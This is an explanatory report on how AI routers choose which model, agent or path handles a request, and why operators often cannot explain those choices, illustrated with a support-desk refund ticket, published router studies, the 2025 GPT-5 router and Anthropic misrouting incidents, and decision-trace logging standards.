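# Explaining AI routing decisions: why operators cannot always say why a system acted as it did

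## What is an AI routing decision, and how is it made?

An AI routing decision is a software system's choice of which model, person, queue or path will handle a piece of work. The component that chooses is the router. Some routers are a handful of fixed rules, some are statistical models trained on past cases, and some are optimisers that assign many jobs at once. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system day to day and is responsible for it, usually without having built it. The provider is the company that builds or hosts the router, or the models behind it.

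These roles appear in different fields. In model selection, a business passes its customers' questions to language models (programs that write text in reply to text), and a router picks which of several models answers each one. Microsoft sells such a router, called "model router". Microsoft is the provider, and a business that uses the router is the operator. In customer service, a contact centre's software classifies the reason for a call, looks up the caller's history and account value, and finds an available agent with suitable skills, according to TechTarget's guide for managers, *AI call routing*. The contact centre is the operator and the software vendor is the provider. In emergency dispatch, control-room software may propose which ambulance should answer a call. The ambulance service is the operator and the software supplier is the provider. In vehicle routing, Uber pairs drivers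 with riders. Uber is both operator and provider, so its staff can inspect the code, which most operators cannot do.

Operators use model selection mostly to save money. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared prices in March 2023 and found that each input token (word fragment) cost 150 times as much with OpenAI's GPT-4 as with GPT-J, a much smaller model. The models and prices have changed since, but it is still wasteful to use an expensive model for a question that a cheaper one can answer.

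### A support desk with three destinations

At an online shop's support desk, for example, each customer message becomes a ticket, and a router sends it to a small model, a large model or a human agent. The small model is quick and cheap. The large model costs several times as much per answer but handles difficult cases better. There are few human agents, and tickets wait in a queue for them. The shop rents the router and both models from a provider. Its support manager can change some settings and reads the complaints, but has never seen the router's code.

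One customer writes that her parcel arrived damaged while she was in hospital, and asks for a refund although the return period ended last week. The router sends her ticket to the small model, which quotes the standard policy and refuses the refund. She complains, and the manager wants to know why the ticket went to that model. The explanation available to the manager depends on how the router works.

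### Fixed rules

A rule-based router checks a list of conditions in order and acts on the first that fits. For example, it might send a ticket to a human if it contains the word "lawyer", to a small model if it has fewer than thirty words, and to a large model otherwise. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that such rules need no training. Anyone who can read the list can trace how a ticket was routed.

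A routing rule can ignore the ticket's content. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (Kumar and Saminathan, 2026) compared four open-source routers on the same 290 tasks. One of them, LiteLLM Router, is a gateway, which is software that sits between an application and several models, spreads the load, and switches models when one fails or a cost limit is reached. (A fallback is when a second model or path handles a request after the first is unavailable or declines.) In the configuration tested, LiteLLM never inspected the text of the request. On a support desk with that router and configuration, the damaged parcel and the hospital stay would not affect where the ticket went.

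### A learned score and a threshold

A learned router replaces the list with a prediction. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) describe a simple version with two destinations. They used about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They sorted the models into tiers by their scores on the site, labelled the top two tiers "strong" and the third "weak", and trained a predictor on the votes. For each question, the predictor estimates the probability p that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's. If p is at least a threshold, α, the question goes to the strong model; otherwise it goes to the weak one.

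Suppose the desk's router splits tickets between its two models in this way, with a threshold of 0.60, and the refund ticket gets p = 0.58. The ticket goes to the small model because its score is below the threshold. Taken at face value, though, that score means the large model would more likely than not have written the better reply. A manager would therefore be wrong to tell the customer that her question "looked simple", because the router chose the small model only because a 58% chance of a better reply was too low to justify paying more.

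The 0.60 threshold usually comes from a budget. In their evaluation, Ong and colleagues looked for thresholds that would send a given percentage of questions to the strong model, and an operator can do the same with a sample of old tickets. So 0.60 may just be the value that sends a third of the traffic to the large model. The 0.58 is harder to explain. When Ong and colleagues prepared the Arena votes for training, they kept which model won and dropped the answers. A predictor trained on such data learns which questions the strong model tends to win, but the data don't show why the winning answer was better.

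With more than two models, each candidate gets its own score. Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, in *Doing More with Less*, a survey of June 2026, write the general rule as follows:

R(q) = the model M that maximises s(q, M) − λ · C(q, M), subject to C(q, M) ≤ B

Here s(q, M) is the predicted quality of model M's answer to question q, C(q, M) is the cost of that answer, B is the most that one answer may cost, and λ sets how much cost counts against quality. Suppose the small model has a predicted quality of 0.80 at 1 cent and the large model 0.90 at 5 cents. With λ at 0.02 per cent spent, the small model scores 0.78 and the large one 0.80, so the ticket goes to the large model. If λ is raised to 0.03, the scores become 0.77 and 0.75, and the same ticket goes to the small model.

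Microsoft's router makes a similar trade-off. Microsoft explains that in the default mode, Balanced, the router considers every model whose predicted quality for that prompt is within a small range of the best, for example 1% to 2%, and picks the most cost-effective one. The router bases its prediction on the whole request, including the operator's standing instructions and the earlier conversation, so two customers who type the same sentence can get different models.

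Routing decisions are also fragile when the models' scores are nearly equal. Moslem and Kelleher describe work by Lai and Ye in which routers that predict a score for each model pick the most expensive one too often as the budget grows, because the top scores are almost tied and a small prediction error changes the choice.

A cost-conscious learned router should estimate how much the large model would add, which is different from how hard the question is. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, show why with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. In it, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gain from using a large model of ability θ₁ instead of a small one of ability θ₂ is then σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d), which peaks when d is halfway between the two abilities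 and shrinks towards zero on either side. If the large model has ability 2 and the small one has ability 0, they succeed 73% and 27% of the time on a question of difficulty 1, a gain of 46 points. The gain is only 4 points on a very easy question (d = −3), where both nearly always succeed, and on a very hard one (d = 5), where both nearly always fail. A router that follows this logic will send both the easiest tickets and the hopeless ones to the small model, so the manager cannot tell from the destination alone which kind a ticket is.

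### Cascades

The routers described so far choose a model before any model has produced output. A cascade instead starts with a cheap model, checks its answer, and moves on to a more expensive model if the answer does not look reliable enough.

Chen and colleagues give an example of a cascade of three models, used to identify which way the gold price was heading from financial headlines. GPT-J answered first, and a small separate model scored the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.96, the system returned the answer. Otherwise it sent the question to a second model, J1-L, and accepted that answer if it scored above 0.37. If neither answer scored high enough, it called GPT-4. On this dataset, the cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheaper models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong.

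An optimisation procedure chose the order of the models and both thresholds together, selecting the combination that gave the most correct answers on training data within a budget of one-fifth of GPT-4's cost. Nobody judged by hand that 0.37 was good enough, and there is no deeper explanation for that value.

At the support desk, a cascade would have the small model draft a reply to the refund ticket. It would then score the draft and send either that draft or a replacement from the large model. If the large model takes over, part of the reason is a draft that the customer never saw. The score can come from a separate scoring model, from the probabilities that the small model assigned to its own words, or from asking the small model how sure it is. Asking the model is the weakest option on the evidence that Moslem and Kelleher collect. Chuang and colleagues compared eight methods and found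 that the confidence models reported in words matched their actual correctness poorly.

Cascades can take more time and money because one ticket may need several answers. According to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), a paper on training such systems, a one-step router can pick any model in a broad pool but cannot revise its choice after seeing the answer, while an ordinary cascade can reconsider but must use the next model in a fixed order. Newer hybrids choose the next model afresh at every step.

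### Assigning many jobs at once

In all of these designs, each ticket gets its own decision. An optimiser instead takes a batch of jobs and a set of workers and looks for the best overall assignment, so the reason a job went to a particular worker can lie entirely in a different job in the batch.

Uber originally sent each rider's request immediately to the nearest available driver, which worked for most people but occasionally produced a long wait. It now collects the riders and drivers in an area over the few seconds after a request, evaluates them in one batch, and pairs them to reduce the average wait. Özkan and Ward, whose research Chicago Booth describes, also argue that the closest driver is not always the right one to send, and their algorithm accounts for demand across the area as well.

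Two drivers and two jobs are enough to see how it works. The table gives driving times in minutes.

| | To job 1 | To job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 4 | 5 |
| Driver B | 6 | 12 |

Driver A is nearer to job 1, but if A takes it, B has to take job 2, and the total is 4 + 12 = 16 minutes. Swapping the jobs reduces the total to 6 + 5 = 11 minutes, so the optimiser sends B to job 1 and A to job 2. The customer at job 1 therefore waits six minutes, even though A is only four minutes away.

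B gets job 1 because B is a long way from job 2, not because of anything about job 1. If job 2 disappeared, A would get job 1. If B's journey to job 2 fell from twelve minutes to under seven, the total for the first pairing would drop below 11 and A would again get job 1, even though nothing about job 1 had changed. This example has only two possible pairings, whereas ten drivers and ten jobs allow more than 3.6 million.

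The choice of model for one request can also depend on other requests. Varangot-Reille and colleagues describe systems that assign models within a budget using integer programming, a method for finding the best set of yes-or-no choices under constraints. If the support desk did this with a daily allowance for the large model, the refund ticket might go to the small model because an unusual number of difficult tickets came in that morning.

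Real systems combine these methods. Moslem and Kelleher describe production routing as a pipeline: a first choice that takes little computation, then a check on the answer, then a rule for escalation. Microsoft's router combines its learned prediction with fixed limits on which models it can use, based on the operator's access and deployment type, and on where data may go. At the desk, a keyword rule might pull out the legal threats, a learned score might split the rest, and a safety check might then redirect a ticket.

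### What "why did it do that?" can ask for

The manager's question about the refund ticket has at least five readings. Assume the two-model router with its threshold of 0.60.

1. **What happened?** The ticket went to the small model, which answered it. There was no fallback and no human involved.
2. **What computation produced it?** The predictor gave 0.58, the threshold was 0.60, and the rule sends anything below the threshold to the small model. One can go on to ask how the text of the ticket became 0.58, and that is a much harder question.
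3. **What would have changed it?** A threshold of 0.58 or lower would have done it, or a message worded so that the score rose by 0.02.
4. **Why is the system set up this way?** Somebody chose 0.60 to keep spending down, or nobody chose it and it came with the software.
5. **Was the decision right?** That depends on whether the large model would have served this customer better, and on whether the improvement was worth the price.

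People ask all five questions with the same word, so it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. The customer mostly cares about the last. If a support team answers the first ("your ticket was handled by our automated assistant"), the reply is true but doesn't answer her question.

The fourth reading concerns people and budgets, and cannot be settled by examining the software. A threshold also means little when it is used with models it was not calibrated for. Kumar and Saminathan ran Ong and colleagues' router at its default threshold on such a pair of models, and it sent all or nearly all tasks to the same tier of model. Two of the other three routers did the same, though they warn that some of this reflects their own configuration choices. Operators of Microsoft's router can choose between Balanced, Quality and Cost modes, according to the software news site InfoQ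 (2026). An operator who has never chosen a mode is using the trade-off Microsoft considers right.

Evidence for the last reading is the hardest to get from a live system. To know whether the small model was the right choice for the refund ticket, someone would need to compare its answer with the large model's, but the large model did not process the ticket. Researchers get round this by running every model on every question. Wang and colleagues did so with 26 models and 800 test questions, then checked where six commercial routers, in 14 settings, would have sent each question. They compared each commercial router with a baseline that picks at random between two well-chosen models, in proportions that give it the same average cost. None of the commercial routers beat the baseline, and some were more than ten percentage points less accurate.

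The authors work at a company, Fastino Labs, and propose their own router, which is a reason for some caution. However, they report that it does no better than the random one, a finding that would not help sell it. Most of the test questions came from benchmarks with checkable answers and look little like letters about damaged parcels. The result still matters for anyone who has to explain a router, because the manager could give a complete and accurate account of how 0.58 fell short of 0.60 without knowing whether the score was any better than chance at picking out the tickets that needed the large model.

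### Explanation, faithful explanation and decision trace

An explanation is an account of why one outcome occurred rather than another, so it depends on which alternative is being considered. The refund ticket went to the small model rather than the large one because of the difference between 0.58 and 0.60. It went to the small model rather than to a human because it did not contain the word "lawyer", which would have triggered the keyword rule.

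A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of a decision, not just a plausible one. "Your question looked straightforward" is plausible for almost any ticket that reaches a small model. For the LiteLLM configuration that Kumar and Saminathan tested, it would be false every time, because the router did not read the question. It is doubtful for many commercial routers too. Microsoft says its router works out how challenging a prompt is. But Wang and colleagues measured how closely the strength of the chosen model tracked the difficulty of the question, on a scale from −1 to +1, and Microsoft's router scored +0.10 in one mode and +0.18 in another. No commercial router exceeded +0.20. Most of them sent nearly all the questions from a given source to a single model, whatever their difficulty, which suggests that they respond more to the kind of text than to how hard it is. A post-hoc explanation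 is one produced afterwards by something other than the decision process. It may be faithful, but somebody has to check. Some designers try to avoid this problem by building routers whose reasons people can read directly.

A decision trace is a stored record of the inputs, steps, scores and outcome of one decision. For routers between models, Kumar and Saminathan recommend logging the candidate models, the choice, the router's confidence, whether a fallback occurred, the cost, the number of tokens and the final outcome. If the record also included the threshold, the manager could reconstruct the comparison of 0.58 with 0.60. Such a record would be less useful to her if the desk used an optimiser. For example, if a trace of the two-driver decision held only the figures for job 1, it would show the software choosing a driver six minutes away over one four minutes away, and a reader would conclude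 that the system was broken.

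## Why can operators often not say why the system acted as it did?

There are several reasons the support manager may be unable to find out why the refund ticket went to the small model. The provider may have the information, or it may be in another customer's request or in a version of the router that no longer runs. There may also never have been a reason of the kind she is asking for. Two incidents from August 2025 illustrate most of these problems. OpenAI's new router for ChatGPT broke on its first day, and Anthropic sent requests for its model Claude to the wrong servers, which its own engineers needed weeks to discover.

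### The decision happens inside the provider's service

An operator who rents a router can see the request that went in and the answer that came back. The scores and thresholds stay on the provider's computers, and sometimes the name of the model that answered does too. The operator has to ask the provider, which can look these things up but may withhold some of them for safety reasons.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as a group of models, some quick and cheap, others slower and better at hard problems, with a router that chose among them. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users took it for a single model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess", and the router was supposed to spare people the choice.

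The router broke the same day. In a post of 8 August, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He said OpenAI was also adjusting the boundary at which the router switched models, and he promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Someone who got a poor answer on 7 August could not have told whether the router had failed, the router had worked but picked a weak model, or a strong model had got the question wrong.

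Specialists could not tell either. Jiaxuan You, whose laboratory at the University of Illinois studies routing, told Goldman that he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models but could not confirm it. William Falcon, who runs the company Lightning AI, said that outsiders did not even know whether the earlier GPT-4 had used a router. Some users suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

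Expensive models were, however, used more overall under the router than before, according to figures that Altman gave soon after the launch. The use of reasoning models (the slower kind, which work through a problem before answering) rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the Plus plan. But a particular user cannot tell from these totals whether the router sent her question to a cheaper model to save money.

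OpenAI partly kept its promise about transparency. Later that August, it let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, and users could see which model had written an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button. But OpenAI did not disclose the router's score or the threshold it was compared against, so users could not tell why the router had chosen that model.

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI switched the router off for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. From then on they got the quick model unless they picked reasoning from a menu. Its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* give the reason as "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, gives other reasons. An unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes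 to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat, and The Decoder itself pointed to the cost of the extra reasoning. These reasons may all be true. Anyone who read the release notes could explain why a hard question got a quick answer that December, but only OpenAI knows how much each reason counted.

ChatGPT now leaves most of the choice to the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November 2026, paying users set a thinking level themselves, while Free and Go users get a model called GPT-5.6 Luna and can select Think for harder questions. Some automatic switching survives:

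- **Usage limits.** A user who reaches the limit on a thinking level may continue with another model.
- **Business accounts.** ChatGPT can add reasoning while the user has Instant, the quickest level, selected. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* explains that a setting called Higher intelligence controls this.
- **Enterprise and education accounts.** Instant no longer switches to a higher level, except in workspaces set up for medical routing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* adds that older models may still reroute requests for safety or personal finance features.

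Models now also make part of the choice themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 announcement, quoted in Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, describes an Instant model that decides when to reason before responding. When it does, there is no separate routing decision to look up. An operator whose staff use ChatGPT therefore has to know the plan, the date and sometimes the user's remaining allowance before it can say whether a router was involved.

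### The records are missing, or sit in separate systems

Even if the provider is willing to help, somebody has to find the right record. At the support desk, the help-desk software stores the customer's message and her later complaint, the gateway stores the time of each request and the name of the model, and the provider may store the score. Unless these systems share an identification number, the manager might find forty requests from the same minute and have no way to tell which one was the refund ticket. A receipt attached to each routed request would solve that. But if no system stored the 0.58, nobody has it, because it existed only for the fraction of a second the router took to make its comparison.

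To repeat the routing decision, the manager would have to resend the earlier conversation along with the message, because a router like Microsoft's scores the whole request. Even then, the router might have changed.

Sometimes an operator has good records of something other than why the system acted as it did. OpenAI gives administrators of Enterprise workspaces a tool called Model Test, which lists the models a staff member can use and the settings that determine this. Administrators can use it to find out why a model is missing from someone's menu. However, it reflects current settings and was not built to explain why a past question got a particular answer.

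### The cause lies in other people's requests

A complete record of one request may not show why the system routed it as it did, as with the driver who got job 1 because he was far from job 2. The record can also leave out the effect of load. Large services spread requests across many servers. Where a request goes can depend on how busy each server is and how the provider has divided the traffic, and only the provider can see all of this.

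Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually full account of such a case. On 5 August 2025, some requests to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens of text at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing (how Anthropic spreads requests across servers) unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-text servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

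About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted, and their answers suffered. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One programmer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. The misrouted share also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

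A customer's own records would have been little help, because the fault was in the choice of server. The customer had asked for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4 had answered, so a log that named the model would have looked normal. The customer had also done nothing to cause the sudden increase at the end of August, so rewriting prompts would not have addressed the cause.

Anthropic's engineers had far more information and still took weeks to diagnose the problem. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company did not investigate until late in the month. By then two more faults had appeared, on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip, and could make the system discard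 the most probable next word. Each fault produced different symptoms, at different rates on different platforms, so the reports contradicted one another.

Anthropic's tests did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so most of August had passed before anyone at the company knew there was something to explain. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately connected them to the change, which was an ordinary one. Anthropic says it had no clear way to link complaints to particular changes in its systems. It began deploying a fix for the routing on 4 September and finished on its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September.

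The compiler fault, though not a routing error, shows why repeating a request may not reproduce a problem. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). It also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on.

### Privacy rules keep people from looking

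Internal controls also hindered Anthropic's engineers by limiting when staff can read users' conversations, particularly those the user has not reported as feedback. These limits protect users, but they kept the engineers from examining many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. It was therefore hard to match the bad answers users had received with Anthropic's routing information.

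A user can get around this by sharing the conversation with the provider. Anthropic asks people to do so with a command in Claude Code or the "thumbs down" button in its apps, and says that specific reports from users helped it isolate the faults. The support desk could also ask the customer for permission to send her ticket to the provider.

Permission to explain a decision is harder to get when the explanation involves someone else. In the two-driver example, a dispatcher may know that job 2 caused the longer wait at job 1 but have no right to tell the customer at job 1 where the customer at job 2 lives. He can truthfully say that the software was reducing total driving time across several jobs, but the customer has to trust him about the rest.

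### The system has changed since

Because complaints arrive late, the provider may have retrained the router, moved the threshold or replaced one of the models by the time the manager looks into the refund ticket. If she resubmits the ticket and it goes to the large model, she learns something about the current router but little about the one that handled the ticket last month.

OpenAI adjusted the switching boundary in August 2025, a day after launch. Smaller changes can be harder to spot. OpenAI says that on 10 January 2026 it shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its settings, because users seemed to prefer faster answers, and lowered a third setting, Extended, by mistake. It restored Extended on 4 February, so for more than three weeks people who chose that setting got less thinking than before. An operator investigating in March could have learned this from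 the release notes, but not from testing the system, because Extended had already been restored.

A moving alias is a model name designed to stay the same when the provider changes the underlying version. The "Latest" option in ChatGPT's menu is an example. In the spring of 2026 it stood for version 5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*, and by late November it stood for GPT-6.2 for users who had received that update. If a log records only "Latest", operators need a dated list of what the name referred to before they can tell which version ran.

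Providers also withdraw old versions. OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so nobody can use ChatGPT to ask them a question from the previous autumn again. OpenAI did not change its API, the interface through which other software calls its models, at the time. If an old version still exists, only the provider has it.

### The router has learned a rule that nobody wrote

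In the cases so far, somebody had the missing information or could have kept it. But with a learned router, the manager could have every number and still not have a reason she could give the customer.

One of the routers released with RouteLLM, the project of Ong and colleagues, shows why. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, set out its formula. The router turns a question into a list of numbers, q. It also has a list of numbers for each model, m, and a table of trained weights, W. It gives model M the score

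δ(M, q) = mᵀWq

and then works out the probability that the strong model would write the better answer:

p = σ(δ(strong, q) − δ(weak, q))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model. If the strong model scores 0.32 more than the weak one on the refund ticket, p is 0.58. Anyone with the weights can check the calculation. But training adjusted all the weights together to predict which model people would prefer, and no single weight stands for "damaged parcel" or "was in hospital".

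Researchers can give a router many questions and see which ones it routes the same way. Kassem and colleagues used questions so simple that a weak model should answer them as well as a strong one. They wrote 50 arithmetic problems with a single kind of operation, such as 15 − 62, and 50 beginners' programming tasks, such as joining the words "apple" and "banana" in JavaScript. They added 540 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and a set of translation requests from real users. A router that used the strong model only when it was worth its price would send nearly all of these to the weak one.

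The researchers tested three RouteLLM routers: the one with the formula above, one built on BERT (a small model often used to classify text), and one built on a larger language model. GPT-4o was the strong model, and the weak ones were Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They also tested two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock, one choosing between Meta models and the other between Anthropic models. The table shows the percentage of questions each router sent to its strong model.

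| Router | Simple programming | Easy LeetCode | Simple sums | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, formula above | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 100 | 100 | 98 | 93.8 |
| RouteLLM, larger language model | 92 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 32 | 24 | 70 | 65.3 |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30 | 7 | 64 | 79.5 |

Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers often choose a model based on the question's category. A question that looks like mathematics or programming goes to the strong model even when it is easy.

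The researchers used RouteLLM's default threshold. A threshold badly placed for these models, as in Kumar and Saminathan's test, could help explain the column of 100% figures, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because at the same threshold the first router sent only 20% of a set of writing questions to GPT-4o. The researchers also tried other thresholds, and between 0.6 and 0.8 the share of mathematics questions sent to GPT-4o fell from 100% to 0%. All the mathematics questions switched models within that range, as one would expect if the router barely distinguished easy mathematics from hard.

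The case against the commercial routers is weaker. They sent most of the simple programming tasks to the cheaper model, as they should, and the Anthropic router did so with 93% of the LeetCode problems. But both routers sent well over half of the simple sums to the strong model, which looks odd. The sets of sums and programming tasks are also small. Still, Wang and colleagues used different questions and reached a similar conclusion about commercial routers.

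On this evidence, the reason a simple subtraction went to the expensive model is closer to "it looked like mathematics" than to "it looked difficult". Nobody at the company wrote or wanted such a rule, so nobody there could have given that explanation from memory.

It is also hard to say where the rule came from. Kassem and colleagues had the training data, and for each test question they retrieved the five most similar examples from it to see whether these explained the choice. They found only a weak correlation on MT-Bench, a standard set of conversational questions.

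### The operator lacks the vocabulary, the access or the time

Even where a reason exists, someone has to be able to find it and put it into words. In *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, a March 2026 interview with Help Net Security, Christian Debes, who heads data analytics and AI at the company SPRYFOX, says executives often buy AI systems based on the vendor's assurances because they have nobody in-house who could evaluate the technology. He thinks of explainability as a "translation layer" between the people who built a system and the business that runs it. He says buyers don't need to understand the model's inner workings, but they should be suspicious of a vendor who cannot explain the model's decisions in plain language.

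Even people with the right training have little time to investigate. Debes says a team that finds a confident wrong answer should look for similar cases, check whether the failure is systematic, and then try to trace what in the input caused it. In his experience, most teams log the error, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on, because the system works nearly all the time and they are under pressure to deliver the next feature. This is one practitioner's impression, without a survey to support it, but it is plausible for a support desk. The manager has other complaints to answer, and her only access to the router may be a form on the provider's website. If the provider replies that the predictor returned 0.58 against a threshold of 0.60, the answer is correct, but she may still not know what to tell the customer.

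### Which of these would better records cure?

Missing and scattered logs are easy to fix, because operators only need to keep the logs and link them. Operators could also use records to explain a decision made inside a provider's service, as long as the provider had to hand them over. If other traffic caused the decision, the record would have to cover the state of the servers, or the rest of the batch, as well as the request. Anthropic's customers could have kept complete logs of their own requests and still not learned the cause. If the system has since changed, a record of the version and threshold would let the manager reconstruct the original comparison, but she could not try a different wording on a router that no longer exists.

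Keeping more records will not explain a learned score. The manager could store every weight in the router alongside the refund ticket and still not know why the ticket got 0.58. Fuller logs also create more of a privacy problem, because they contain more of what customers wrote and somebody has to decide who may read them. Longer records also don't help a manager who has no time to investigate a ticket.

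## What does a decision trace record, and what does it leave out?

A decision trace starts with an identifier. When the help-desk software receives the refund ticket, it attaches a long random number and passes both to the gateway, which passes them to the router, and so on. Each program writes an entry, called a span, that records this number, a start time, an end time, the span that led to it and some named facts, such as which model the program called. Another program can later collect every span with the same number and arrange them in a tree, with the ticket at the top and the call to the model further down.

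This works only if every program passes the number on. Otherwise, the manager has to go back to matching records by time of day. A program that writes no span causes a worse problem, because the tree looks complete without it.

### The refund ticket, entry by entry

Suppose the shop ran the whole desk itself and kept every record. Its trace of the refund ticket might look like the invented example below. The right-hand column shows which meaning of "why did it do that?" each entry answers.

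| Time | Entry | Reading it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07.12 | Help desk receives ticket 8812 | What happened? |
| 14:03:07.13 | Keyword rule finds no "lawyer" and leaves the ticket to the models | What happened? What would have changed it? |
| 14:03:07.14 | Router, version 2.3, scores the ticket 0.58 | What computation produced it? |
| 14:03:07.14 | Threshold is 0.60, so the router picks the small model | What computation produced it? What would have changed it? |
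| 14:03:07.14 | Settings file 12, in force since 2 March: "hold the large model to a third of traffic" | Why is the system set up this way? |
| 14:03:07.15 | Gateway requests "support-small-latest"; the version of 18 April answers; no fallback | What happened? |
| 14:03:09.31 | Small model finishes normally after 95 tokens | What happened? |
| 14:03:09.40 | Help desk sends the reply | What happened? |
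| Two days later | Help desk links a complaint to ticket 8812 | None by itself |

The manager can use four of the nine entries to answer only the simplest reading of the question. She can compare the score with the threshold, but she would have to run the router again to find out which different wording would have sent the ticket to the large model.

In practice, the settings entry is the one most likely to be missing, because a trace normally begins when the request arrives, and somebody chose the threshold months earlier. The shop can fix this with little effort by recording the settings file's version number in each trace and keeping a dated note of who changed the file and why.

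The trace doesn't show whether the router chose correctly, because the large model never saw the ticket. The customer's complaint is evidence of a bad choice, but the customer might have complained about the large model's answer too. A bad routing choice also raises no error, according to a software developer's blog post, *Your Model Router Is a Load Balancer That Cannot See the Load* (tianpan.co, 2026). In the trace above, the small model "finishes normally", so an alarm that watches for failures would not have gone off.

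### How much of this the common format covers

Few operators build all their own software, so the programs at a support desk need to use the same names for the data they record. In OpenObserve's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions practical guide*, two engineers and a software framework record the model's name as "model", "llm_model_name" and "openai.request.model", so nobody can combine the records on one screen. A monitoring module for Drupal, a system for building websites, had this problem with its own field names. *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions* proposes writing the standard names alongside the old ones until a later release drops the old set.

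The standard field names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how software records its own activity. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* list the fields for a call to a language model. The software must record the type of operation, the provider, and the name of the requested model, if available. The conventions also recommend recording other details, including the model that responded, an identifier for the response, the reason the model stopped writing, and the number of tokens.

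A model alias can point to different versions over time, so it helps to record the requested model and the responding model in separate fields. In the conventions' examples, the request is for "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". A shop that had logged both would know which version answered the refund ticket, if its supplier returned the exact name.

The provider field is required, but the conventions allow it to name a different company from the one that ran the model, since many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format. The conventions suggest using the model names and server address to work out which system handled the request.

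The version of OpenTelemetry's conventions published before their reorganisation in June 2026 has no model-call fields for the candidates a router considered, its score or its threshold. Operators that run their own router can record these in custom fields, but those that rent one don't have the values to record.

The format is also unfinished. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the June reorganisation moved the conventions into their own repository, where they were still labelled "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) could find no public timeline for a stable version, though it considered the core ideas settled enough to build on. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing tools not to change the version of the conventions their tools write by default, so two programs at the same desk may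 use names from different versions.

Adding tracing to a new framework takes "substantial engineering time", according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of that work while engineers review the result.

Many organisations do not yet monitor their language-model features at all. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, surveyed 300 IT and engineering leaders with the research firm ETR. About 80% of their organisations built or ran features based on language models, but only 45% had built monitoring for them from open-source parts, and 25% used a dedicated product. The figures come from a Grafana Labs announcement that also launched such a product, carried in Estado de Minas as *Grafana Labs traça caminho para operações agentivas* (2026).

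### What a trace misses because of where it is recorded

A span can contain only information available to the program that wrote it. Wang, who works for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, says its gateway can record the requested and served models, the delay, the tokens, the cost and the routing it performs. He acknowledges that it cannot record planning or document searches inside the operator's own application, or calls that bypass the gateway. If the shop's software looked up the wrong returns policy before contacting the gateway, the gateway's trace would contain a normal request and answer.

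Routing can also happen inside the service that an application calls. Fugu, a service from the Japanese company Sakana AI, looks to its customers like a single model, but a coordinator inside it assembles a pool of models from different companies and gives them the roles of thinker, worker and verifier. Thoughtworks' *Sakana AI's Fugu* objects that this puts routing in a layer that the team building the application "neither controls nor observes". The team's own trace can record the call to Fugu but not the assignment of roles, because the team has no software inside Fugu to write a span. For the same reason, Anthropic's customers could not see when it misrouted their requests in 2025.

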